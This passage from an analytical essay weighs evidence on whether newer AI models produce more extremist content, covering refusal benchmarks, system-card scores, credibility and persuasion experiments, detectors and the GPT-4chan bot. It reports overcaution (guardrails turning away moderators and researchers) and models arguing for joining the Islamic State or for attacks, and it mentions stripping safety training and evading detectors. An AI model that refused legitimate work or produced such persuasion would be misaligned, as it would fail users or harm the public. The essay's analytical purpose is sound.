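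The study's figures are also inconsistent. The changes that Ford and colleagues report, such as a rise of 8 points for GPT, match the appendix but not the main text. The main text gives GPT-4o's rates as 4.3 per cent for text and 6.7 per cent with images, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's as below 3 per cent for both. With those figures, the rise would be about 21 points for GPT and more than 16 for Claude, and Qwen's improvement would disappear.

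The appendix is more likely to be right than the main text, because it fits better with Ford and colleagues' statement that text-only prompts worked better than prompts with images on the older models. This is true of three of the four older models in the appendix, but of none of the three with exact figures in the main text.

Ford and colleagues' account of refusals is inconsistent. They write that the Claude models refused outright more often than any others in both rounds, but a table in their appendix puts the chance of an outright refusal at about 3 per cent or less for both Claude models, and at 83 per cent for GPT-4o on prompts with images. Both the text and the table indicate that GPT-5 refused outright less often than GPT-4o.

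Few of the study's prompts seem to have been about extremism. Their three categories were illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. One was a request for a singer's home address, and another was for a paragraph to persuade a friend to vote for Donald Trump based on a meme. The study also counted an attack as successful if it produced any harmful content, however mild. The study is good evidence that a new generation of models can do worse than the last on the same prompts, but weak evidence about extremist content.

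### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on antisemitic requests

ADL's *The Safety Divide* gave 17 open-weight models ten prompts, ten times each, and compared their responses with those of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The prompts covered Holocaust denial, antisemitic conspiracy theories, white supremacist material, explosives and untraceable guns.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on every measure. It refused 69 per cent of requests, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4o, and its rate of harmful content was 26 per cent, compared with zero. ADL also counted "evasions", mostly hedged compliance, which rose from 1 to 6 per cent.

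The fall in refusals explains at most half of the increase in harmful content that ADL found. If GPT-5 answered 13 more requests in every 100 and all 13 answers were harmful, the harmful rate would rise by 13 points. The rest of the increase must have come from requests that GPT-4o also answered, but without producing anything ADL counted as harmful.

Some of those answers may not have been harmful. ADL searched for keywords such as "kill", "weapon", "racist" and "discriminate", which would also match an answer explaining why a conspiracy theory is racist. On one prompt, GPT-4o usually opened with a warning about the subject, whereas GPT-5 left out the warning and discussed the prejudice in the body of its answer. A longer discussion like this is more likely to include a keyword. ADL also had people review responses, but it acknowledges that some may have been misclassified, and it concluded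 that GPT-5's lower score did not necessarily mean its answers were worse.

The test also used only ten prompts. If GPT-5 gave harmful answers to just three of them almost every time, its harmful rate would be nearly 30 per cent. The result agrees with other evidence that GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4o, including the self-harm test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but the increase in harm is less certain.

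ADL combined its three measures in a "guardrail score":

score = *a* × refusal rate + *b* × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − harmful rate)

ADL varied the weights *a* and *b* by prompt, counting refusals more where it thought a model should always refuse. GPT-4o scored 0.94 and GPT-5 scored 0.75. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99, partly because it refused nearly every prompt, which is also why ADL left it out of most of its results.

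Microsoft's Phi models show why it helps to read the answers as well as count refusals. On one prompt, the smallest Phi-3 model wrote off-topic nonsense, while a larger one wrote more coherently but repeated the stereotypes in the prompt. Phi-4, the next generation, sometimes refused and otherwise suggested a more accurate and less prejudiced version of what the user wanted. The larger Phi-3's greater capability made its answer more harmful, and Phi-4's different disposition then reduced the harm. ADL presents this as tentative evidence because it comes from a few examples.

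A model can evidently detect one form of antisemitism but not another. No open-weight model refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, while the prompt for Holocaust denial material produced harmful content only 14 per cent of the time.

### Six chatbots and one sudden change

In January 2026 ADL published a much larger test of six companies' models. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 conversations, held between August and October 2025, on 37 topics. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists the scores out of 100:

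| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

ADL was mainly testing whether models recognise and rebut prejudice when ordinary users bring it up, so its scores are not refusal rates. In one test, it gave each model an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points supporting it. A model scored higher if it declined and explained why, and lower if it complied. ADL did not try to imitate determined extremists.

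The models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some of the summaries gave arguments for a hateful theory without counterarguments or any indication that the theory was harmful. The models also did better on well-known antisemitic claims than on narratives from extremist movements across the political spectrum. A developer that trained its next model mainly on those claims could therefore raise its score without making much progress on extremism.

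The index compares developers at one point in time, so it can't show whether any of them improved. Claude and Grok were 59 points apart on it, whereas none of the four pairs of older and newer models that Ford and colleagues tested differed by more than 10 points overall. The scales are different, but a user's choice of developer probably matters more than whether they have that developer's latest model.

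A chatbot's behaviour can also change suddenly without a new model generation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including some that praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that controlled how Grok replied to other people's posts, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. If so, a researcher who tested the model through the API that week might have found nothing unusual.

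### OpenAI's own scores

Developers test each new model against its predecessors and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's cards are especially useful here because they report extremism as a separate category. The score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's rules, so it includes harmless answers as well as refusals. OpenAI runs the test without its product filters, so the scores describe the model and not ChatGPT as a whole.

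The first five rows below are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and cover models that reason before answering. The last four are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update about the faster models that most ChatGPT users get. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Extremism | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 100 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100 | 92.7 |
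| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 92.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 94.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 92.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 90.6 | 98.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on extremism and better on hate, but these percentages are based on small numbers. Every extremism score in the table is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests that the test has about 53 extremism prompts. If so, GPT-5.4 failed none of them, GPT-5.5 failed four and GPT-5.6 Sol failed two. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. If they were equally reliable and disagreed on four prompts, the same model would fail all four one time in eight. A perfect score on 53 prompts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent.

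The test may also have changed. The newer models' hate scores fit a set of 57 prompts exactly, but those of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do not, so OpenAI may have scored the older models on a different set. It merged its hate and harassment categories in the July card, which could explain the difference.

The scores for GPT-5.3 Instant are another reason to be suspicious of the comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant gave GPT-5.3 Instant 100 per cent on extremism and 90.4 per cent on hate, but the August card gives it 94.3 and 100 per cent. Its extremism score fell and its hate score rose, as they appear to have done between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, even though the generation was the same. OpenAI must have used a different test or a later version of GPT-5.3 Instant.

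These scores appear to show no clear change on extremism between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI also found no statistically significant difference on extremism or hate between the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it replaced in ChatGPT.

Extremism and hate scores can also move in opposite directions. In OpenAI's comparison, the extremism score rose from 98.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 Instant to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant, while the hate score fell from 89.7 to 80.2 per cent.

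OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules in ordinary use by taking real conversations with GPT-5.5, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final answer, and checking the new answers with a classifier. It predicted that about 9 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break the harassment policy, and that the model would break the rules overall about as often as GPT-5.5. This method covers what people really ask, but few people ask for extremist propaganda, so even a large sample may contain too few such requests to compare two models.

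GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports that it matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety tests and was much harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Part of the second result comes from the choice of prompts. One test used fixed prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. These prompts covered biological, violent and cyber risks, but not propaganda. Astra also improved on a test in which the attacker adapted its approach over several messages, which is better evidence of real progress.

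### Refusing the wrong people

A model that refused every request mentioning extremism couldn't help a moderator deciding whether the leaflet breaks a website's rules, a teacher preparing a lesson on it, or a novelist who needs the old families' leader to sound convincing. The perfect extremism scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 could reflect good judgement or excessive caution, and it's impossible to tell which from those scores alone.

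Extremism researchers have complained for some time that guardrails block their work. In a note for the Middlebury center that first compared GPT-2 and GPT-3, Jackson and Berger suggested that language models could do some of the laborious work of analysing extremist texts, but wrote that "existing guardrails prevent most such work". They were describing the models available around the end of 2023 and gave no refusal rates.

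The complaint is less true of more recent models, at least for classification. Nikolaev and Mattheis were able to use several models to search for extremist speech, and Llama 3 judged thousands of texts for XGUARD, although it would hardly ever write extremist text itself. But asking a model whether a text is extremist is a much milder request than asking it to write or explain one, so models may still refuse researchers who need examples or close analysis.

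Such refusals do more harm when more people have good reasons to ask. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with extremist text. Of these, 980 are moderators, teachers, novelists and others with good reasons, and 20 want propaganda. The refusal rates below are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses propagandists | 90% | 80% |
| Refuses everyone else | 30% | 5% |
| Propagandists who get help | 2 | 4 |
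| Legitimate users turned away | 294 | 49 |

On harmful requests alone, the newer model looks worse, since it helps four propagandists instead of two. But it also turns away 245 fewer people who had a good reason to ask. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage the two additional propagandists could do with the text. The newer model is probably better if the text is a leaflet they could have written themselves, but it would clearly be worse if the text is detailed help with an attack.

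OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. According to the system card, Astra is also less likely to add needless or judgemental warnings. Safety and helpfulness can improve together because a more capable model can be better at working out what a user wants, and can often analyse an extremist leaflet for a teacher without writing a new one for a propagandist. These results come from OpenAI's own tests across many subjects, and they do not show how often Astra refuses requests from people working on extremism.

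Astra's refusals can also depend on who is asking, because OpenAI trained the model so that it can apply a stricter standard to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A novelist and a flagged user could therefore get different answers to the same request. Outside researchers who test only with new accounts will not find out how the model treats flagged users.

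## Is the writing of newer models more credible and persuasive?

Credibility improved quickly in the early generations. By 2022, specialists attributed paragraphs written by a fine-tuned GPT-3 to the Islamic State as often as they did the group's real ones, so later models had little room to improve on short texts. Newer models also seem more persuasive on ordinary political issues, although the gains now come more from post-training than from model size. Researchers don't know whether newer models are better at drawing people into extremism, because they can't ethically run the experiment.

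Credibility is the extent to which readers believe that a synthetic text came from the movement it imitates. It is separate from persuasion. Suppose a model writes the leaflet against the newcomers. One stallholder may believe that the old families wrote it but remain unpersuaded, while another may recognise it as a chatbot's work and still come to agree with it. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes far-right images that were obviously artificial but still conveyed the movement's narratives. To test credibility, researchers mix synthetic texts with genuine ones and ask readers where each came from. To test persuasion, they compare the opinions of people who saw a text with those of a control group who did not.

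### News stories from three sizes of GPT-2

The first credibility tests across model sizes used news stories. Solaiman and colleagues report that Kreps and McCain had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article. They generated 20 continuations with each model and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models around 75 per cent of the time, roughly the same as real *New York Times* articles.

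Picking the best of 20 stories hides most of a model's failures, so Kreps and McCain ran a second test without hand-picking, in which a script removed stories with obvious faults, such as stray advertisements. Increasing the model's size from 355 to 774 million parameters improved credibility more than increasing it from 774 million to 1.5 billion, although each increase roughly doubled the size. The second increase improved the best stories more than the average one.

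Kreps and McCain also split credibility into clarity, accuracy and believability. Accuracy varied most between the models, but believability mattered more to readers, who often explained away mistakes they noticed. This helps explain why the smallest of the three models was not far behind the others in credibility.

These results are weak evidence about extremist writing. A forum post has to seem plausible, as a news story does, but it also has to get the movement's slang right, and testing that requires readers who know the slang.

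### Islamic State paragraphs and incel posts

For *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) recruited academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of how the Islamic State or incels write. According to Baele and Brace, the study used GPT-3, fine-tuned in 2022 with time and resources deliberately limited to match what an extremist group could manage.

The experts in one survey read paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines, and those in the other read incel forum posts. In both surveys, they had to separate the movement's texts from other texts in two tasks. In one task, they didn't know that a model had written some of the texts. In the other, they were warned beforehand that some were synthetic.

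Without the warning, experts attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87 per cent of their evaluations, and the real ones in 86 per cent. With the warning, they did only slightly better than random guessing and had little confidence in their answers, according to CREST's summary of the work. Baele and colleagues also found that the incel posts were highly credible.

The experts treated the fake and real paragraphs alike. The one-point difference is too small to show that GPT-3 wrote more convincingly than the Islamic State. Even with 200 evaluations of each kind of paragraph, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points, and several evaluations by the same expert are not independent.

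The unwarned experts also had the fairly narrow task of deciding whether a paragraph came from the Islamic State or from somewhere else, and a paragraph full of the group's vocabulary would naturally look like the group's work. The warned experts had a reason to look for signs of machine writing, so their near-random performance is the stronger evidence.

CREST describes the texts in the survey as a random sample, but they can hardly have been a random sample of everything GPT-3 wrote. Even the researchers' best procedure generated a lot of "junk", meaning text that was not credible at first glance. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the movement's language made small corrections, for example to muddled geography. Only a small minority was highly credible as it stood. Yet if the experts rejected all the junk they saw, it made up no more than 13 per cent of the fake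 paragraphs in the survey. The sample therefore probably came from output that the researchers had already screened, and perhaps corrected. If so, the 87 per cent measures what GPT-3 and a knowledgeable editor could produce together.

GPT-3 was also weaker at writing long texts. It was good at insulting labels for out-groups and at short anecdotes, but the longer a text grew, the more correction it needed. The survey used single paragraphs and forum posts, which were short enough to suit GPT-3.

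A newer model could hardly beat GPT-3 on this survey, since readers already attributed GPT-3's paragraphs to the group as often as paragraphs the group had written. But it could produce less junk, need fewer corrections and stay more coherent in long texts. These improvements would raise the share of answers good enough to use, which is one of the factors that determine how much usable output a model produces.

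Suppose a propagandist wants 300 paragraphs, and takes one minute to read each output and five minutes to correct each one that needs it (these figures are invented).

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Junk | 50% | 5% |
| Usable after correction | 45% | 15% |
| Usable as it stands | 5% | 80% |
| Outputs needed for 300 usable paragraphs | 600 | 316 |
| Hours of work | 32.5 | 9.2 |

A survey of the 300 finished paragraphs might find no difference between the two models, although the newer one saved more than two-thirds of the work.

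It is less certain that newer models know each movement's language better. Baele and Brace note that developers typically remove extremist material from training data, which makes it harder for a model to learn a subculture's slang. Slang also changes after a model's training ends. A newer model might therefore write a much better-argued leaflet than GPT-3 but still need fine-tuning, or a few good examples, to sound like an insider.

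### Can software tell?

Software might recognise synthetic text even when human readers can't. OpenAI tested this on GPT-2 by giving detectors equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, so that guessing would be right half the time. Solaiman and colleagues report that a simple detector based on single words and word pairs was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent for the largest. A language model trained as a detector was right about 95 per cent of the time for the largest.

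OpenAI also found that detectors trained on text from a large model worked on text from smaller ones, but those trained on a small model did worse on larger ones. An existing detector is therefore likely to be less accurate on text from a new, bigger model. Short texts were harder to classify. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only at about 70 words, and many forum posts are shorter than that. In OpenAI's tests, limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step made its output easier for software to detect, while other researchers found that the same limit made text harder for people to recognise as machine-written.

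Text from fine-tuned models was harder to detect. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector that relied on the original model fell to 76 per cent. The Middlebury researchers, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, tried Grover, a system built to write and detect fake news. Its largest version had recognised text from Grover models 92 per cent of the time. It caught only a small percentage of their fine-tuned models' texts, although it almost never mistook human writing for synthetic.

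A detector like that is nearly useless for judging one post but could still expose an account that posts often. Suppose it flags 2 per cent of synthetic posts and 0.1 per cent of genuine ones. It would then have a 91 per cent chance of flagging at least two of 200 posts from an account run by a model, and a less than 2 per cent chance of doing so for an account run by a person. The Middlebury researchers made a similar argument, but the method fails if a propagandist spreads the posts over many new accounts.

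*When Detection Fails* (2025), which studies social media, assumes an attacker who has a stance to promote, fine-tunes a model to copy a platform's style, and keeps the model private. These assumptions are reasonable for extremist propaganda, and they leave the defender with no samples from the model to train a detector on.

A single text is probably harder to classify as human or synthetic in 2026. Models are larger, fine-tuning is easier, and so many people use chatbots for ordinary writing that a synthetic post is not suspicious in itself. Solaiman and colleagues expected detectors based only on a text's content to become insufficient as models' writing became more like human writing. They recommended also looking at behaviour, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and which accounts are connected. A better model does not remove these signs,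 because they do not depend on the quality of the writing.

### Model size and single messages

Persuasion experiments have been much larger than credibility tests, but they have mostly dealt with ordinary politics. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues. In the study, which *PNAS* published in 2025, 25,982 US adults each read a model's message, a human's message or nothing. The messages were about 150 to 250 words long.

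A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position. Larger models did better, and the researchers' estimate of the difference can be written as:

gain in percentage points = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model ÷ size of smaller model)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, whether the model grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 150 to 300 billion. The larger doubling costs far more, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues describe the returns as sharply diminishing.

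They also write that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. The formula does not quite support this, because it predicts that a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the average effect. Direct comparisons support it better, since Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The formula predicts a gap of at least 4.7 points if the two leading models have at least 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed.

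Persuasiveness may therefore have levelled off among the leading models, and Hackenburg and colleagues offer a reason. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they controlled for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. Message length, readability and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion either. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on these criteria.

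This explanation fits the early history of extremist output. The copy of GPT-2 that attacked Christianity and Islam in turn would have failed to keep to one side, so a successor would have been a significant improvement just by staying consistent. A model that is already consistent can't improve in this way.

The levelling-off is not settled. The researchers had not planned the analysis of clarity and consistency in advance, and their statistical tests showed no sign that the curve flattens more than the formula implies. They also did not train the models to persuade, and they tested only single messages.

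### Two versions of GPT-4o

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a later and larger project published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults for their opinion on a political issue before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

The study's design allowed separate estimates of the effects of model size, later training and prompting. The study measured size by the amount of computation used in pre-training.

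| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | +1.6 |
| Ten times the computation, models given identical later training | +1.8 |
| Ten times the computation, models as their developers trained them | +0.3 (95% interval −1.2 to +1.9) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | +2.3 |
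| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, developers' own models | +0.6 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | +2.3 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a single message, GPT-4o | +2.9 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in their later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, an improvement that large would take about 160 times as much computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger, so ranking the models by size or name would have given the wrong order.

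OpenAI has not disclosed what changed in GPT-4o, but Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a form of later training whose details are known. They trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning models on successful conversations made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

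The most persuasive models and prompts produced many checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when asked to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, since a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone or structure of a reply.

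Models that made more claims also made more false ones. An automatic check rated 81 per cent of claims across the experiments as accurate, but the share was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version of GPT-4o than for the older one. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

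It is unclear how far this mechanism applies to extremist content. A conspiracy theory about newcomers can draw on many supposed facts, which a model could produce faster than anyone could check them. Such claims matter less in a leaflet that appeals to loyalty or resentment. Extremist propaganda often combines supposed facts with these appeals, and the experiments did not test that combination.

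### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

The models in that project were the leading ones in May 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer ones in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In August 2025 they compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 with campaign advertisements. In November they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 but did not repeat the comparison with advertisements.

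A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported making illegal immigrants eligible for lower college fees by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement, which was adjusted from an earlier experiment. Claude was the most persuasive chatbot and Grok was generally the least.

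The chatbots had more opportunity to persuade than the advertisements. A typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot, while an advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, long enough for perhaps 150 spoken words. The comparison is fair for a campaign choosing between the two formats, but it does not isolate the quality of the arguments. We also can't compare Chen and colleagues' results with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues counted people who ended up on one side, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement along a scale.

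Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Part of their evidence is that an earlier experiment, which used Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But they did not run Claude 3.5 again alongside the new models, so other differences between the experiments could explain the change. Grok 4's results also fit their conclusion poorly, because they indicate that general capability is not enough to make a model persuasive. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, but was the weakest persuader overall.

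The value of factual prompts also depended on the model, so a prompt that works well for one generation may make another less persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. In their August experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other models' small gains were within the margin of error.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) cites the argument that persuasiveness scores are not comparable between systems with different degrees of interactivity. The 2024 experiments used single messages and the 2025 experiments used conversations, so the larger effects in the later experiments are partly due to format. None of these experiments included the models that led the rankings in November 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

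### Will the model argue for a harmful position?

In Chen and colleagues' August experiment, every chatbot argued for the side it was assigned, which is unsurprising when the topic is the minimum wage. A model may refuse to argue for terrorism, however, and its persuasiveness matters only if it complies.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure models' willingness to attempt persuasion. Its 600 topics range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. They instruct the model under test to convince a user of a statement. Another model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. A judge model then decides whether each reply attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it would succeed.

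Many of the models tried to persuade the user on harmful topics, including radicalisation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the Islamic State, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini argued for random attacks on pedestrians. In the 2026 follow-up described earlier, GPT models refused almost all the extreme requests, but Gemini 3 Pro rarely refused. OpenAI's and Google's models seem to have moved in different directions, although GPT-4o mini was a small model and may not represent its generation.

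The test counts weak and brilliant arguments equally, so it measures a model's willingness to argue rather than its skill. It complements the experiments on ordinary politics, which measure only skill. But multiplying the two results would not give a model's persuasive power on extremist topics, because a model that argues well about college fees may argue poorly for violence, particularly if its safety training makes it hesitant even when it complies.

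### Counting the techniques of propaganda

Another approach is to examine the text itself. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked models to write propaganda supporting the central claims of 1,000 news articles. An automatic classifier labelled 99 per cent of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, along with 99 per cent of Mistral Small 3's and 77 per cent of Llama 3.1's. On samples of Llama's output, human annotators agreed with the classifier at least 90 per cent of the time.

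A second classifier checked each sentence for particular techniques. All three models used more emotionally loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to group pride than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as the humans, and Mistral about twice as often. GPT-4o used name-calling about as much as the humans did, and the other two models used it less.

In the experiment on single messages, the amount of emotional language did not predict persuasion. This is evidence against concluding that GPT-4o writes more effective propaganda than people do. It also counts against the emotional style as an explanation for why synthetic propaganda persuades, which Jose and colleagues suggest it may help to provide. Heavy use of stock techniques may even be a sign of caricature. Skilled propagandists try not to sound like propagandists, but a model asked for "propaganda"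 may write what most people imagine propaganda to be.

The classifiers worked one sentence at a time and could mistake a news report about a frightening event for an appeal to fear. The articles also covered ordinary news, so an article could be full of propaganda techniques without being extremist.

The refusals are better evidence of how model generations differ. GPT-4 refused the request to write propaganda, its successor GPT-4o complied, and OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1 and o3, refused, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most fluent model was therefore not always the most likely to comply. Jose and colleagues also showed that developers can deliberately change how readily a model produces propaganda. Further training cut the share of Llama's articles that the classifier judged to be propaganda from 77 per cent to between 10 and 28 per cent, depending on the method.

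Jose and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with GPT-3, a model from 2020, as evidence that synthetic propaganda affects readers. After reading GPT-3's propaganda, 43.5 per cent of participants agreed with the claim it promoted, compared with 24.4 per cent of those who had read nothing. That is a considerable shift in opinion, but agreeing with a claim in a survey is a much smaller step than joining a movement.

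### Why a change of opinion is not radicalisation

In the hypothetical town, a model might persuade people that newcomers should pay a higher fee for a market stall, which is an ordinary political position. The same model may have no effect on whether people believe the extremist claim that the town can survive only if newcomers never vote, because far fewer people start out undecided about it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects varied widely even between ordinary issues and were smaller for affirmative action than for veterans' healthcare. For part of their UK work, they chose issues with moderate public support so that opinions had room to move either way. This makes sense for measuring persuasion in general, but it leaves out extremist positions.

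An average also doesn't show how a change in opinion is spread across people. A ten-point shift on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved from one end to the other. The average may be what matters for an election, but the few people who change the most matter more for political violence, and an experiment on a general sample will include hardly any of them.

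Radicalisation also takes time and involves more than reading. Lavie-Driver and van der Linden model radicalisation through social media as a loop in which exposure to extremist content can create support for extremism, and existing support leads people to seek out more content. A survey experiment breaks this loop by randomly assigning what people see. This allows it to identify a cause, but a nine-minute conversation with a paid participant leaves out the choices, friendships and repeated contact through which someone becomes committed. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a survey would keep up a demanding political argument with a chatbot.

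The experiments could also understate the danger. A lonely person who spends every evening with a chatbot may be easier to influence than a survey participant, and months of contact could have more effect than nine minutes. The results on ordinary opinions set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a model could influence such a person.

A direct test would have to expose randomly chosen people to the best extremist propaganda a model can write and count how many became extremists. If the propaganda worked, the researchers would have caused the harm they were studying, and explaining the experiment to participants afterwards might not undo it. In the UK experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Kowal and colleagues consider such human tests ethically infeasible in many cases. They point to an undisclosed persuasion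 study on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which was severely criticised even though it avoided extremist ideologies.

Even without the ethical problem, an experiment would need a dauntingly large sample. Suppose that an older model's propaganda led one reader in 10,000 to support violence and a newer model's led two in 10,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. The total would be about six times the number who took part in all the UK experiments.

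Researchers can ethically test how well models talk people out of harmful beliefs. Kowal and colleagues cite work in which conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Repeating such an experiment with each new generation of models would show whether they were getting better at changing deeply held beliefs, but not whether the same skill works as well for drawing people into extremism, since a model arguing against a conspiracy theory can rely on facts.

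## What changes when anyone can download and retrain the model?

A newer model's refusals affect only people who have to use that model as its developer trained it. With a closed model, that is every user, because users never have their own copy. If a company retired a chatbot that would write a leaflet against newcomers, the long-established families who wanted the leaflet could not go back to that chatbot.

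Extremists who download an open-weight model could keep using it to write leaflets after the developer publishes a stricter successor, and the developer would never see their requests. They could also remove the successor's safety training, as someone had done with the two models that complied with nearly all requests in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Llama 3's low rate of extremist output in XGUARD therefore applies only to the model as Meta published it, and an altered copy could produce more.

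Open-weight models do not necessarily behave worse on release, as Falcon3's good result in that benchmark showed. *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the benchmark, says the main danger comes after release, when neither the developer nor a government can restrict or withdraw the file. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add their own filters, but users who dislike those filters can switch hosts.

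### The 4chan bot

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, published a video about a model called GPT-4chan. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* and an article in The Gradient identify the base model as GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, not OpenAI as the name might suggest.

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The collection covered 2016 to 2019 and, according to the case study *Automated Trolling*, held over 134 million posts. Kilcher then deployed bots running the model on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in 24 hours.

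Users were confused at first but soon worked out from the pace of the posts that the poster was a bot. Kilcher said that people mostly wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. This fits the earlier advice from Solaiman and colleagues to watch how accounts behave as well as what they write. A slower bot might have lasted longer, though Kilcher did not test that.

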